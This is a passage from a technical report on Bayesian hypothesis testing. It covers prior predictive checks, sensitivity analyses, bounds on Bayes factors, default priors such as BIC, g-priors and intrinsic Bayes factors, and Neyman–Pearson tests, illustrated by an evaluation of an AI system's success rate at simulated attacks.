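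Asking experts brings its own arbitrary choices, so two teams could question the same experts and arrive at different priors. Bayesian Spectacles' *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation* sorts these choices into decisions about the setup, the questioning, and how to combine the experts' answers.

In the ten-attempt example, suppose comparable AI systems had succeeded in about a fifth of their attempts at similar tasks. The evaluators might then give the alternative a Beta(1, 4) prior, which has a mean of 20% and a density that falls steadily as the success rate rises.

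### Simulating data from the prior

A prior is easier to judge by the data it predicts than by its formula. In a **prior predictive check**, the analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set with that value, and repeats this many times. If the simulated data look absurd to someone who knows the subject, the analyst discards the prior.

The table shows original calculations for four priors on the success rate. The first two percentage columns are predictions for ten attempts, before any results. The last two use the actual result of three successes, and the Bayes factors compare each prior with a fixed rate of 5%.

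| Prior under H1 | No successes | Eight or more | BF10 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 49% | 49% | 0.22 | 30% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 9% | 27% | 8.7 | 33% |
| Beta(1, 4) | 29% | 1.5% | 11.4 | 27% |
| Beta(18, 2) | almost 0% | 90% | 0.04 | 70% |

The Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives a 97% probability to the AI system either failing all ten attempts or succeeding in all ten. Three successes are therefore unlikely under this prior, and the Bayes factor favours the 5% rate by 4.5 to 1. Yet the prior adds only 0.01 to the count of successes and to the count of failures, so the posterior mean is practically the observed proportion. This prior is an example of how a supposedly uninformative prior can be very informative once the likelihood translates it into data, a point that *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* attributes to earlier work on prior predictive checks.

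The check would also have revealed a problem with the Beta(18, 2) prior. It gives three or fewer successes a probability of about 0.05%, and few evaluators would be that sure of seeing more than three. The uniform prior is less clearly unreasonable, but it gives a 27% chance of at least eight successes, which seems high for an attack that would take a person 20 hours.

Lee and Vanpaemel report a similar case in a model of how people make quick decisions. Seemingly harmless uniform priors on two of its parameters produced many predicted response-time distributions that started too early and were too narrow. Priors concentrated near the middle of each parameter's range gave realistic predictions.

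Yao and Gelman apply the same idea to bets. Suppose an estimate is one standard error above zero. A flat prior then gives an 84% probability that the true effect is positive, so the analyst should accept a bet at odds of 5 to 1 that it is. Most people would refuse, because noise alone often produces such estimates. Their refusal shows they know something the prior leaves out. With a normal prior centred on zero whose standard deviation equals the standard error, the probability falls to 76%. Wide priors can therefore also cause problems in estimation when the data are weak and the question is the sign of an effect.

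A prior predictive check rules out bad priors but doesn't identify a single best one. Beta(1, 4) passes, but Beta(1, 3) or Beta(1, 6) might too, so the analyst still needs to report results for a range of priors.

### Fixing the prior and testing the calculation

The analyst should record the prior before seeing the results. For a normal mean with z = 2.5, someone who chooses the prior's width afterwards can report any Bayes factor from 5.5 against the null to overwhelming support for it. Thorngren and colleagues describe how a researcher can do this without meaning to bias the result. A common algorithm for computing marginal likelihoods runs faster with narrower priors, so a researcher may trim the priors to fit the posterior. Trimming leaves the posterior the same but raises the marginal likelihood. If the researcher then reports the original priors, believing the two versions are equivalent,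 readers cannot detect the error.

Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, put these precautions into a longer procedure:

1. Specify how the data arise for given parameter values.
2. Choose the priors, on both the parameters and the hypotheses, and ideally check them by simulation.
3. Compute the Bayes factor at least twice on the same data, to see whether the numerical approximation is stable.
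4. Check on simulated data that the calculation is accurate.
5. Use simulations to find out how much the Bayes factor varies from one data set to another.
6. Interpret the real Bayes factor if it passes these checks. Otherwise, improve the experiment or acknowledge its limits.

Step 4 is simulation-based calibration. The analyst picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior odds, draws parameters from its prior, simulates data, and computes the posterior probability of each hypothesis. Over many repetitions, the average posterior probability of a hypothesis must equal its prior probability. Schad and colleagues ran this 500 times with even prior odds and got an average of 49.9% for the alternative. When they fitted models that wrongly assumed the effect was the same for everyone, the average rose to 58.6%. An analyst who made this mistake would overstate the evidence for effects, even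 with a carefully chosen prior.

Step 5 can give disappointing results. In the correctly specified analysis with 15 simulated participants, the true hypothesis had an average posterior probability of only 72% or 73%. For the ten-attempt evaluation, with even prior odds between a 5% success rate and the Beta(1, 4) alternative, the average is lower, at 62% (calculated for this report). The actual result of three successes was more informative than most and gives the alternative a posterior probability of 92%.

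If the analyst has to make a decision, Schad and colleagues add a stage that sets the threshold according to how good or bad each outcome would be. They regard the usual threshold of 10 as a convention. Their illustrative values are 1 for a true discovery, −1.5 for a false one, 0.5 for correctly claiming nothing and −0.5 for missing a real effect. With even prior odds, these values imply claiming a discovery whenever BF10 exceeds 1.33. They admit the values are arbitrary, but a threshold of 10 also implies a set of values, and most people who use it never state them.

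The full procedure takes a lot of computing, so Schad and colleagues suggest running it once for a research programme whose studies have similar designs. This would suit evaluators who give the same tasks to each new AI system.

### Reporting a range of priors

The simplest sensitivity analysis recomputes the Bayes factor over a range of priors that the analyst stated in advance. In the ten-attempt example, the evaluators could keep the Beta(1, b) form and vary b from 1 to 9, which lowers the prior mean success rate from 50% to 10%. BF10 then stays between 6.7 and 12.0. It drops below 1 only when b exceeds about 29, where the prior mean is just 3.3%. Readers learn far more from these figures, which are original calculations, than they would from "BF10 = 11.4" alone.

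They could still mislead, because every prior in this family has its highest density at zero. Beta(18, 2), which is outside the family, reverses the result. The range should therefore cover where the prior is centred as well as how wide it is.

Franck and Gramacy (2020), in *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling*, recommend plotting a **Bayes factor surface**, which shows the logarithm of the Bayes factor for every combination of the settings that define the prior. They simulated data with a clear trend, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0021. The Bayes factor strongly favoured a trend under narrow priors near the estimated slope, but was inconclusive under wide priors. Narrow priors far from that estimate gave very strong evidence for no trend. When each Bayes factor takes a long time to compute, they calculate a limited number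 and fit a smooth statistical surface through them.

Johnson and colleagues introduced a related tool, the **Bayes factor function**, in 2023. It expresses the Bayes factor from a common test statistic as a function of the standardised effect size, so readers can look up the Bayes factor for the effect size that interests them. A simplified version puts the whole prior on a single effect of δ standard errors, which gives BF10 = exp(zδ − δ²/2). For z = 2.5, this is 7.4 at δ = 1, peaks at 22.8 at δ = 2.5, returns to 1 at δ = 5 and falls to 0.05 at δ = 6. The data therefore support a positive effect over none only if that effect is smaller than 5 standard errors. A single Bayes factor based on a prior spread over many effect sizes would average these values.

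Analysts can also report the flip point, which Lovric tabulates for a normal mean. With 100 observations and z = 1.96, the flip point is a prior standard deviation of 0.64 times that of a single observation. Many reasonable priors are wider than that, so which model the evidence favors depends on the choice of prior. With z = 3, the flip point is 9.0 times, and almost no one expects effects that large.

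The evidence is exactly neutral at the flip point, so reporting it alone can make a result look more robust than it is. With 100 observations and z = 2.5, the flip point is a prior standard deviation of 2.26, but BF10 exceeds 3 only for prior standard deviations between about 0.09 and 0.71. A report should also give this narrower range.

### Many Bayes factors from one fit

For complicated models, a single fit can take hours or days, and a sensitivity curve might need dozens. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, get the whole curve from one additional fit. Write γ for the setting to vary, such as the width of the prior. The method has four steps:

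1. Compute an ordinary Bayes factor at one reference value, γ₀.
2. Fit an extended version of H1 that treats γ as another unknown, with a uniform prior over the range of interest.
3. Estimate the posterior density of γ in the extended model.
4. Compute BF10(γ) = BF10(γ₀) × p(γ | data) / p(γ₀ | data) for any γ in the range.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Because the prior on γ is uniform, the posterior density of γ is proportional to the probability of the data given γ, which is the marginal likelihood of H1 at that width. The ratio of the posterior densities at two widths therefore equals the ratio of the marginal likelihoods of H1 at those widths. Multiplying this ratio by the Bayes factor at the reference width gives the Bayes factor between H1 at the other width and H0.

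Step 3 is the main source of error because the posterior is available only as a finite set of random draws. Bartoš and colleagues use an estimator that averages ratios of prior densities over the draws. The likelihood cancels because γ affects the data only through the other parameters, so it doesn't need to be evaluated. In a test with a known answer, the estimator was within 1–2% of that answer even at the edges of the range. It becomes less reliable where the posterior has few draws, and the method works best with only one or two settings. An error in the reference Bayes factor scales the entire curve up or down.

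Bartoš and colleagues also reanalyse nine published experiments that claimed to find precognition. In a model that ignores publication bias, the Bayes factor for an effect exceeds 100 for almost every prior width they tried. When they add models of publication bias, it stays close to or below 1 across the same range. Neither result depends much on the prior width, but they support opposite conclusions, so varying the prior doesn't reveal a mistake elsewhere in the model.

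### Bounds over classes of priors

An analyst who can't defend any particular prior can still put an upper bound on the evidence against the null by calculating it under the most favourable prior. Berger and Sellke used such bounds in 1987 to argue that p-values exaggerate the evidence against a null. The table gives original calculations for a normal mean with z = 2.5 and a two-sided p-value of 0.012. The last column assumes even prior odds.

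| Priors allowed under H1 | Largest BF10 | Smallest posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any prior | 22.8 | 4% |
| Symmetric about zero | 11.4 | 8% |
| Symmetric about zero, with a single peak there | 6.9 | 13% |
| Normal, centred on zero | 5.5 | 15% |

The bound of 22.8 comes from putting the whole prior on the observed value, which gives exp(z²/2). Nobody could have chosen that prior without seeing the data. Requiring symmetry halves the bound, because half the prior must then be on the opposite side of zero, where it makes the observed value very unlikely. Among priors with a single peak at zero, the most favourable is uniform out to about 3.5 standard errors on each side.

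Sellke, Bayarri and Berger derived a bound that needs only the p-value. If the null is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. If the null is false, small values are more likely, and a convenient family of densities for this is ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1. The Bayes factor for an observed p is then ξp^(ξ−1), which is largest when ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting this value gives

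BF10 ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p),

for any p below 1/e, or about 0.37. At p = 0.012 the bound is about 6.7. It isn't a limit on every possible prior, as the table shows, but it is close to the limit for priors with a single peak at zero.

Bounds like these can show that a result is weaker than it looks. For a p-value of 0.012 to mean a 1.2% probability that the null is true, the Bayes factor would have to be about 80 with even prior odds, and no prior on the effect can produce one that large. At z = 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, a normal prior centred on zero can give a Bayes factor of at most 2.1, so no choice of width can make the result strong evidence.

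The formula doesn't work in reverse. Thorngren and colleagues found that nearly every paper on exoplanet atmospheres that used Bayes factors had put them into the formula to get a p-value, then converted the p-value into a number of standard errors, or "sigmas". This turns odds of 23 to 1 into a three-sigma result, which sounds much more impressive than a 4% chance that the simpler model is right. The formula was derived for tests with a known p-value, and these papers had no such test.

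None of these bounds can show support for a null hypothesis. Each class in the table includes priors so concentrated around zero that H1 and H0 predict the same data, which gives a Bayes factor of 1. The largest BF10 over the class therefore can't be less than 1, even if the estimate is exactly zero. A maximum of 1 means that the data provide no evidence against the null, but it doesn't measure any evidence for it. The largest possible BF01 doesn't help either, because a wide enough prior can make BF01 arbitrarily large.

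To put a lower bound on the support for a null, the analyst has to exclude alternatives that are too close to it. For example, if the estimate is exactly zero and the normal prior must have a standard deviation of at least ten standard errors, BF01 is at least 10. This bound depends entirely on the minimum width, so the analyst needs to justify that width, for example by using the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Evaluators face the same problem when an AI system has failed every attempt, because a success rate close enough to zero predicts that result almost as well as a rate of exactly zero.

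## Default priors and Bayes factors meant to need no choice

An evaluator facing a new kind of task may have no earlier results to build a prior from, and someone comparing hundreds of statistical models can't choose each prior carefully. Statisticians have therefore proposed default priors, which an analyst can use without knowing the subject, and modified Bayes factors that can be used with very diffuse or even improper priors. All of these proposals still set the prior's width somehow, though in some of them a little algebra is needed to see where.

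### BIC and the prior worth one observation

The most widely used default has no prior in its formula. The **Bayesian information criterion** (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978, gives each statistical model the score

BIC = −2 ln L(θ̂) + k ln n,

where L(θ̂) is the best-fit likelihood, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better, and the Bayes factor is approximately

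BF10 ≈ exp((BIC0 − BIC1)/2).

The score comes from the Laplace approximation, which puts the log marginal likelihood at about

ln L(θ̂) + ln π(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det A.

With n independent observations, the curvature matrix A is about n times the curvature from one observation, so the last term contains −(k/2) ln n. BIC keeps the terms that grow with n and drops the rest, including the prior density π(θ̂). But the dropped terms multiply the Bayes factor by a constant, which does not approach 1 as n grows.

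Kass and Wasserman showed in 1995 that the dropped terms nearly cancel under the **unit-information prior**, a normal distribution centred on the null value that carries as much information as one observation. For a normal mean, the prior's standard deviation is σ, the same as that of a single measurement. Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras (2012), in *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions*, write the prior variance as c² times that of a unit-information prior. The prior is then worth 1/c² observations, and BIC corresponds to c = 1.

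For a normal mean, BIC gives BF10 = exp(z²/2)/√n. At z = 2.5, this is 2.3 for 100 observations and 0.23 for 10,000, so with the larger sample BIC favours the null by 4.4 to 1. The switch to favouring the null happens at about 518 observations and is an instance of Lindley's result. (Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

BIC therefore works like a significance test with a threshold that tightens as the sample grows. It favours the alternative when p is below 13% for 10 observations, below 3.2% for 100 and below 0.24% for 10,000. With fewer than 47 observations, its threshold is looser than 5%.

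The convention that the prior carries as much information as one observation is hard to apply when it isn't clear what counts as an observation. If an AI system makes ten attempts at each of 230 tasks, n could be 230 or 2,300, and the choice changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 3.2 for each extra parameter. The information in one observation can also depend on the unknown parameter, in which case, as Dellaportas and colleagues point out, analysts can't generally construct an exact unit-information prior. For example, one attempt carries information 1/(θ(1 − θ)) about a success rate θ. Using the null value of 5% for θ gives a normal prior with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, which puts 41% of its probability on negative success rates. BIC gives a plausible Bayes factor of 8.1 against the null for three successes in ten, but with so few attempts that number doesn't correspond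 to any sensible normal prior.

### Zellner's g-prior and its information paradox

A regression model explains an outcome by a set of predictors. With p candidate predictors there are 2^p possible models, so setting each prior by hand soon becomes impossible. Zellner's **g-prior**, from 1986, gives the coefficients a normal distribution centred on zero with covariance

g σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where X contains the values of the predictors and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Without the g, this is the sampling covariance of the usual estimates. So g measures the prior variance in squared standard errors, as it did for the normal mean earlier, and the units of the predictors don't affect the Bayes factor. The analyst has only g to choose. Setting g = n gives a unit-information prior, and making g huge favours the null whatever the data.

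Any fixed g has another problem. For a model with k predictors against one with only an intercept, the Bayes factor is

BF10 = (1 + g)^((n−1−k)/2) / (1 + g(1 − R²))^((n−1)/2),

where R² is the share of the variance that the predictors explain. Suppose five data points lie exactly on a sloping line. Then R² is 1, and a significance test gives a p-value of zero. But with g = 5 the Bayes factor is only 6^1.5, or about 15. This is the **information paradox**: the evidence becomes overwhelming while the Bayes factor stays finite. It happens because the width of the prior is proportional to σ. An exact fit needs σ to be almost zero, which makes the slope an enormous number of σs, and a normal prior gives such values almost no probability.

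### Cauchy priors and mixtures of g-priors

Jeffreys had already met this problem when testing a normal mean. He used a Cauchy prior, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has much heavier tails. According to *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection* (Bayarri, Berger and colleagues, 2012), he chose it so that the Bayes factor would grow without limit as the test statistic did. Zellner and Siow extended the idea to regression in 1980, using a multivariate Cauchy prior with scale matrix n σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹.

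A heavy-tailed prior still needs a scale, which sets the width of its middle. A Cauchy prior puts half its probability within one scale unit of zero, so a scale of 1 implies an even chance that the true mean is more than one standard deviation from the null. In 2009, Rouder and colleagues recommended a scale of 1 for psychologists' t-tests, and others objected that effects in social science are rarely so large. The accompanying software now offers scales of 0.71, 1 and 1.41 as "medium", "wide" and "ultrawide".

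A Cauchy prior is also an average of g-priors, with g drawn from a suitable distribution. Liang and colleagues developed this idea in 2008 as **mixtures of g-priors**, in which g is unknown and has its own prior. One version of their hyper-g prior has density ½(1 + g)^(−3/2) and a median of 3. Its heavy tail removes the information paradox except in the smallest samples.

The table gives BF10 for a normal mean with known variance at z = 2.5.

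| Default | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Cauchy, scale 0.71 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Cauchy, scale 1.41 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Hyper-g | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Under the hyper-g prior, the Bayes factor for a normal mean is (exp(z²/2) − 1)/z², which doesn't depend on n. It approaches ½ as z approaches zero, so even a million observations with a sample mean of exactly zero would favor the null by only 2 to 1. An evaluator trying to show that a change made no difference to an AI system would get very little evidence for that under this prior.

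Liang and colleagues' hyper-g/n prior corrects this by making the typical value of g grow with the sample size, which again ties the prior to the information in one observation. The median of g is 3n, and when the data match the null exactly, BF01 grows roughly as √n, as it does for BIC.

### Choosing a prior by criteria

Most of these proposals began with an attractive prior, and statisticians studied its behaviour afterwards. Bayarri and colleagues instead listed the properties a default should have and asked how far those properties determine the prior. They have seven criteria:

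1. Priors on parameters that appear in only one model are proper and not arbitrarily vague.
2. With unlimited data, the posterior probability of the true model goes to 1.
3. If the best-fit likelihood ratio against the null goes to infinity in a sample of fixed size, so does the Bayes factor.
4. If the prior depends on the sample size, it settles down to a fixed proper prior as the sample grows.
5. A sample of the smallest usable size doesn't favour either model.
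6. Changing the units of measurement doesn't change the answer.
7. If all the models keep their form under some transformation of the data, such as a shift or a rescaling, the prior preserves this.

The fifth criterion, predictive matching, goes back to Jeffreys. Suppose two models have an unknown centre and spread and differ only in the shape of the noise. Two observations are just enough to set the centre and spread, so they shouldn't favour either shape. With the improper prior 1/σ in both models, each marginal likelihood is exactly 1/(2|y₁ − y₂|), whatever the shapes, so the Bayes factor is 1. This partly answers Robert's complaint that nothing justifies using "the same" arbitrary constant in two models, because here anyone can check that the constants match. Matching matters most when models differ by many parameters, because errors in the priors' widths multiply.

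For regression, the criteria determine much of the prior. They support the prior 1/σ for the noise, and they require the prior on the coefficients to be centred at zero with a width proportional to σ. Predictive matching also singles out Zellner's matrix among priors of this general type. Together with some arguments from convenience, this leads to a mixture of g-priors with Cauchy-like tails, which leaves one number to choose, the scale ρ of the prior variance. Bayarri and colleagues call this the most difficult choice, because their criteria require only that ρ doesn't depend on n and isn't below a certain minimum.

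They recommend ρ = 1/(k + 1) for k predictors and an intercept, partly because it resembles a unit-information prior. Using the minimum, 1/(k + 2), would change the Bayes factor by at most 65% for data that fit the null as well as possible. But ρ = 1 also meets those requirements. With nine predictors and data that fit the null equally well, it would strengthen the support for the null by a factor of about 32,000 relative to the recommended value. The criteria therefore rule out many bad priors, but choosing the prior's width still requires a judgement about what is reasonable.

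### Three priors for a success rate

The usual default priors for the success rate in the ten-attempt evaluation are beta distributions. One of these, the uniform prior, gave a Bayes factor of 8.7 against a rate of 5%. An analyst who treated all odds of success as equally plausible, rather than all rates, would get a different prior.

Jeffreys's rule avoids this by making the prior density proportional to the square root of the information in one observation. The resulting probabilities are the same whether the analyst works with rates or odds. For a success rate, the rule gives Beta(½, ½), which puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Under this prior, the marginal likelihood of three successes and seven failures in a particular order is B(3.5, 7.5)/π = 0.000546, and BF10 is 6.2. Invariance is a good reason to prefer one shape to another, but it provides no information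 about how often AI systems succeed at simulated attacks.

The **Haldane prior**, Beta(0, 0), adds nothing to the counts of successes and failures, so the posterior mean is exactly the observed 30%. Its density, c/(θ(1 − θ)), rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that its integral is infinite, which leaves c arbitrary. The Bayes factor is about 45c, so it can take any positive value. Proper priors close to Haldane's don't solve the problem, because the Bayes factor then depends on how close they are. Beta(0.01, 0.01) gave a BF10 of 0.22, and Beta(0.0001, 0.0001) would give about 0.002.

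### Spending part of the data on the prior

An improper prior usually becomes a proper posterior after a few observations. Berger and Pericchi's **intrinsic Bayes factor**, from 1996, uses this fact:

1. Take a minimal training sample, which *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection* defines as one that makes the posteriors proper when no smaller part of it would.
2. Use the posterior from the training sample as the prior for the rest of the data.
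3. Compute the Bayes factor on the rest. The arbitrary constant has gone, because the posterior is an ordinary distribution.
4. Repeat for every possible training sample and average the results.

The fourth step exists because the choice of training sample is itself arbitrary, as *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) explains. For a normal mean with a flat prior and σ = 1, a single observation x is enough for training, and the Bayes factor on the rest is exp((z² − x²)/2)/√n. With ten observations and z = 2.5, the Bayes factor is 7.2 if the training observation is 0 and 1.0 if it is 2.

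Averaging removes this dependence but requires a choice of average. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) lists arithmetic, geometric, harmonic, median and expected versions, and proposes a lower bound over training samples, including imaginary ones. The arithmetic average is never smaller than the geometric one. The direction of the ratio also matters, because the average of BF10 is not the inverse of the average of BF01.

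O'Hagan's **fractional Bayes factor**, from 1995, avoids choosing a subset by training on a fraction b of the whole likelihood. The likelihood raised to the power b resembles the likelihood from a fraction b of the data. For each model, the method computes

q = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ)^b π(θ) dθ,

and the fractional Bayes factor is q₁/q₀. If π contains an arbitrary constant, it appears in both integrals and cancels. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the result is

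BF10 = √b × exp((1 − b)z²/2).

The formula no longer contains the prior width, but the analyst must now choose b. The standard choice is b = m/n, where m is the size of the minimal training sample. With m = 1 this nearly reproduces BIC, and for z = 2.5 it gives Bayes factors of 2.2 at n = 100 and 0.23 at n = 10,000. An analyst who preferred b = 1/√n would get 5.3 and 2.2, which favour the alternative at both sample sizes.

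In large samples, the arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor and the fractional Bayes factor with b = m/n both behave like ordinary Bayes factors under particular proper priors, known as intrinsic priors (*Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing*, 2008). Each method therefore approximates a Bayesian comparison, but it also effectively uses a prior of definite width that the analyst never writes down.

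Ten attempts are too few for this reassurance to hold. With the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), a minimal training sample is one success and one failure. That uses a fifth of the attempts and a third of the successes, which are the main evidence against a rate of 5%. Updating on this pair gives a uniform prior, and the remaining two successes and six failures then give a BF10 of only 2.2. Averaging over training samples doesn't help because all 21 possible pairs give the same Bayes factor.

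The fractional version with b = 0.2 gives 5.3. Its implied prior is Beta(0.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 30%, so the evaluators would be testing an alternative centred on their own result. With a thousand attempts, b would be 0.002 and the training would use a negligible part of the data. If all ten attempts had failed, neither method would work with the Haldane prior, because no training sample would contain a success and the fractional version's integrals would be infinite.

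### Compensating for a diffuse prior

Other proposals keep the diffuse prior and cancel the penalty it causes. In *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, Ormerod and colleagues introduce cake priors, named for the aim of having one's cake (diffuse priors) and eating it (sensible tests). If model j has d parameters, its prior variance is h^(1/d) times that of a unit-information prior. Widening the prior then multiplies each marginal likelihood by 1/√h, however many parameters the model has. This factor cancels in the Bayes factor, so h can go to infinity, which leaves BIC, exactly or approximately depending on the example.

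This doesn't work for a point null, which has no parameters to widen. Ormerod and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second sample with an unknown mean, which has the same distribution under both hypotheses. The null now has one parameter, with a prior variance proportional to h, and the alternative has two, each with a prior variance proportional to √h. The imaginary mean therefore has a far wider prior under the null than under the alternative, although it is supposed to be treated the same under both. The method in effect penalises the null for an irrelevant parameter by just enough to offset the alternative's penalty for the real one.

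Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst still has a choice to make. If the analyst multiplies h by a different constant in each model, the constants remain in the limit and multiply the Bayes factor. One choice of constants gives BIC, and another reproduces an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. They don't think the model or the data can determine the constants, because any rule for choosing them trades false positives against false negatives. They defend equal constants on the grounds that these give the simplest formula and that, as far as they know, nobody in the literature uses unequal ones.

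Dellaportas and colleagues adjust the prior odds to compensate for diffuse priors. They worry that a prior narrow enough to give reasonable Bayes factors may be too narrow for estimation, so they let the analyst choose the width c to suit estimation. They then make each model's prior probability proportional to c^d, which cancels the penalty for diffuseness. The results for z = 2.5 and 100 observations are as follows.

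| c | BF10 | Prior odds for H1 | Posterior odds for H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 100 | 2.3 |

This stabilizes the posterior odds but leaves the Bayes factor as sensitive as before, so it doesn't help someone who reports only the Bayes factor. The analyst also has to accept prior odds of 100 to 1 for the alternative merely because its prior is wide. The stable value of 2.3 depends on giving the two models equal probabilities at c = 1, which is the unit-information convention again.

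Spitzner (2011), in *Neutral-data comparisons for Bayesian testing*, asks the analyst to imagine data that would support neither hypothesis. The **neutral-data comparison** is the Bayes factor for the real data divided by the Bayes factor for these neutral data. Spitzner regards a diffuse prior as an incomplete description of what the analyst believes. If the description were complete, the neutral data would have a Bayes factor of 1 and the division would change nothing. When the prior is diffuse, their Bayes factor measures how much the prior has biased the comparison, and dividing by it removes the bias.

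Suppose the evaluators regard two successes in ten as neutral between a success rate of 5% and some other rate. The comparison for three successes is then 7.1 with the uniform prior, 6.3 with the Jeffreys prior and 5.4 with the Haldane prior, whose arbitrary constant cancels. These priors agree closely here, although they previously gave 8.7, 6.2 and no answer. But if the evaluators regard one success as neutral instead, the uniform prior gives 30. Spitzner acknowledges that the neutral data have to come from prior knowledge. This may still be progress, because evaluators probably find it easier to say which result would leave them undecided than to draw a density over success rates.

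### Does a default-free Bayes factor exist?

Default priors and Bayes factors meant to need no choice still involve one. A marginal likelihood is an average, which needs weights, and every method above supplies them or something equivalent. The choices lead to these results for three successes in ten trials, tested against a rate of 5%.

| Method | What it fixes | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | All rates equally plausible | 8.7 |
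| BIC | Prior worth one attempt | 8.1 |
| Jeffreys prior | Same answer for rates and odds | 6.2 |
| Fractional, from the Haldane prior | b = 0.2 | 5.3 |
| Intrinsic, from the Haldane prior | One success and one failure for training | 2.2 |
| Haldane prior alone | Nothing | Undefined |

Conventions still have advantages. An analyst who always uses BIC can't widen or narrow the prior to get a preferred answer. Readers can recompute BIC from the best-fit likelihoods and the sample size, and they can compare results from different laboratories without studying each one's priors. For someone comparing thousands of regression models, there may be no practical alternative.

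These advantages depend on everyone using the same convention. In the table, the Bayes factor is 2.2 under one default and 8.7 under another. On Kass and Raftery's scale, the first is barely worth mentioning and the second is positive evidence. An analyst who picks a default after seeing the results therefore has almost as much freedom as one who picks the prior's width.

A default prior can also represent a hypothesis that nobody holds. Ormerod and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a person tried to influence a random event generator by thought, with 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials. The success rate was 50.018%, with a p-value of about 0.0003 against 50%. With the Jeffreys prior, the Bayes factor favours pure chance by about 19 to 1. But that prior gives only about a 0.1% probability to rates between 49.9% and 50.1%, and anyone who believed in such an influence would presumably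 expect it to be tiny. With a uniform prior over that narrow range, the Bayes factor is 42 to 1 against pure chance. A slight bias in the equipment would explain the result better than psychic powers, but the default prior makes either hard to detect.

A default prior is therefore easiest to justify when the analyst specifies it before seeing the data and has no better information about the size of the effect. Evaluators who know how comparable AI systems performed do have better information, so for them a default Bayes factor is more useful when reported beside the one from their informed prior. Readers can then see from any large gap between the two how much the conclusion depends on the evaluators' prior.

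## Significance tests and e-values

A significance test needs no prior, not even a default one. It limits how often the analyst would reject a true null hypothesis, and the limit holds for every parameter value that the null allows. An e-value gives a similar guarantee while keeping the form of a Bayes factor, so the two together show what a prior-free guarantee covers and what it leaves to judgement. (Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

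### What a Neyman–Pearson test guarantees

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a test as a decision rule that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The analyst chooses a null hypothesis, a test statistic and a significance level α, then picks the set of results that will reject the null. The probability that a result falls in that set must be at most α under every distribution in the null.

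We can use the ten attempts to test, at the 5% significance level, the null hypothesis that the success rate is at most 5%. If the rate is exactly 5%, the probability of two or more successes is 8.6%, which is above the significance level, and the probability of three or more is 1.15%. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis if there are three or more successes. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of a false rejection drops to about 0.01%. The calculation never averages over rates, so it needs no weights for them.

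The guarantee does not limit the proportion of rejections that are mistaken. Suppose that 19 of every 20 AI systems tested have a success rate of 5% and the other has a rate of 30%. The rule then detects the more capable system 62% of the time, but about 26% of its rejections are false. Calculating that 26% requires the proportion of capable systems, which is a prior probability.

### Where judgement enters

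A significance test retains the null hypothesis unless the data are strong evidence against it, so the conclusion depends heavily on which hypothesis the analyst chooses as the null. Suppose the AI system succeeds once in ten attempts. The p-value is 0.40 against a success rate of at most 5% and 0.38 against a rate of at least 20%, so neither null is rejected. An evaluator who acts only on a rejection will therefore treat the system as harmless if the first hypothesis is the null and as dangerous if the second is.

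The analyst also chooses the test statistic. Counting completed attacks doesn't distinguish a system that always fails at the last step from one that always fails at the first, but the average number of steps would. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, rate p-values as only partly independent of the analyst, because most problems allow several p-values and the analyst decides which to report. The result also depends on the significance level. At 1% instead of 5%, the rejection region starts at four successes, so three in ten is no longer enough.

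The stopping rule is harder to see, because someone who has only the data can't tell what it was. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads, heads, tails and then heads five times. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair is 0.035 if the plan was to toss it eight times, and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row.

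Evaluators who check the p-value after every attempt and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05 lose the guarantee that their chance of a false rejection is at most 0.05. If the true rate is 5%, that chance is 6.9% within 16 attempts and 9.1% within 28. With unlimited attempts, they would be certain to reject eventually.

Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers get money for 30 more patients because the result looks promising. Recomputing the p-value on all 80 patients is invalid, and so are the standard rules for combining two p-values. Even if the researchers stop at 50, the original p-value can be invalid if they would have continued had the first results been different.

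### Power needs an assumed effect

Power is the probability of rejecting the null when a stated alternative is true. A rule that rejects the null after three or more successes in ten attempts has 7% power if the true rate is 10%, 32% if it is 20%, 62% if it is 30% and 95% if it is 50%. The evaluators have to assume a true rate to plan the number of attempts. Reaching 80% power at the 5% level takes 14 attempts if they assume 30%, and 27 if they assume 20%.

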